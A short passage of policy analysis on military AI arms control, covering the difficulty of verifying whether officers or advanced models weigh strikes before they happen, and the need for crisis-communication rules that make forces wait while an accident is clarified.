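Verification would also be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from a crater whether an officer considered the strike before approving it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. A government that doubted its rival's compliance would have little reason to slow its own decisions, and Bessent's account includes no call for either side to do so.

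The planned memorandum on crisis communication may be more useful, because it could help each side find out whether a strike was a mistake. It would still need a rule about what forces do in the meantime. If a call between the two militaries took two hours to clear up an accident, units on a 48-minute cycle would act twice more during the call unless they had orders to wait.
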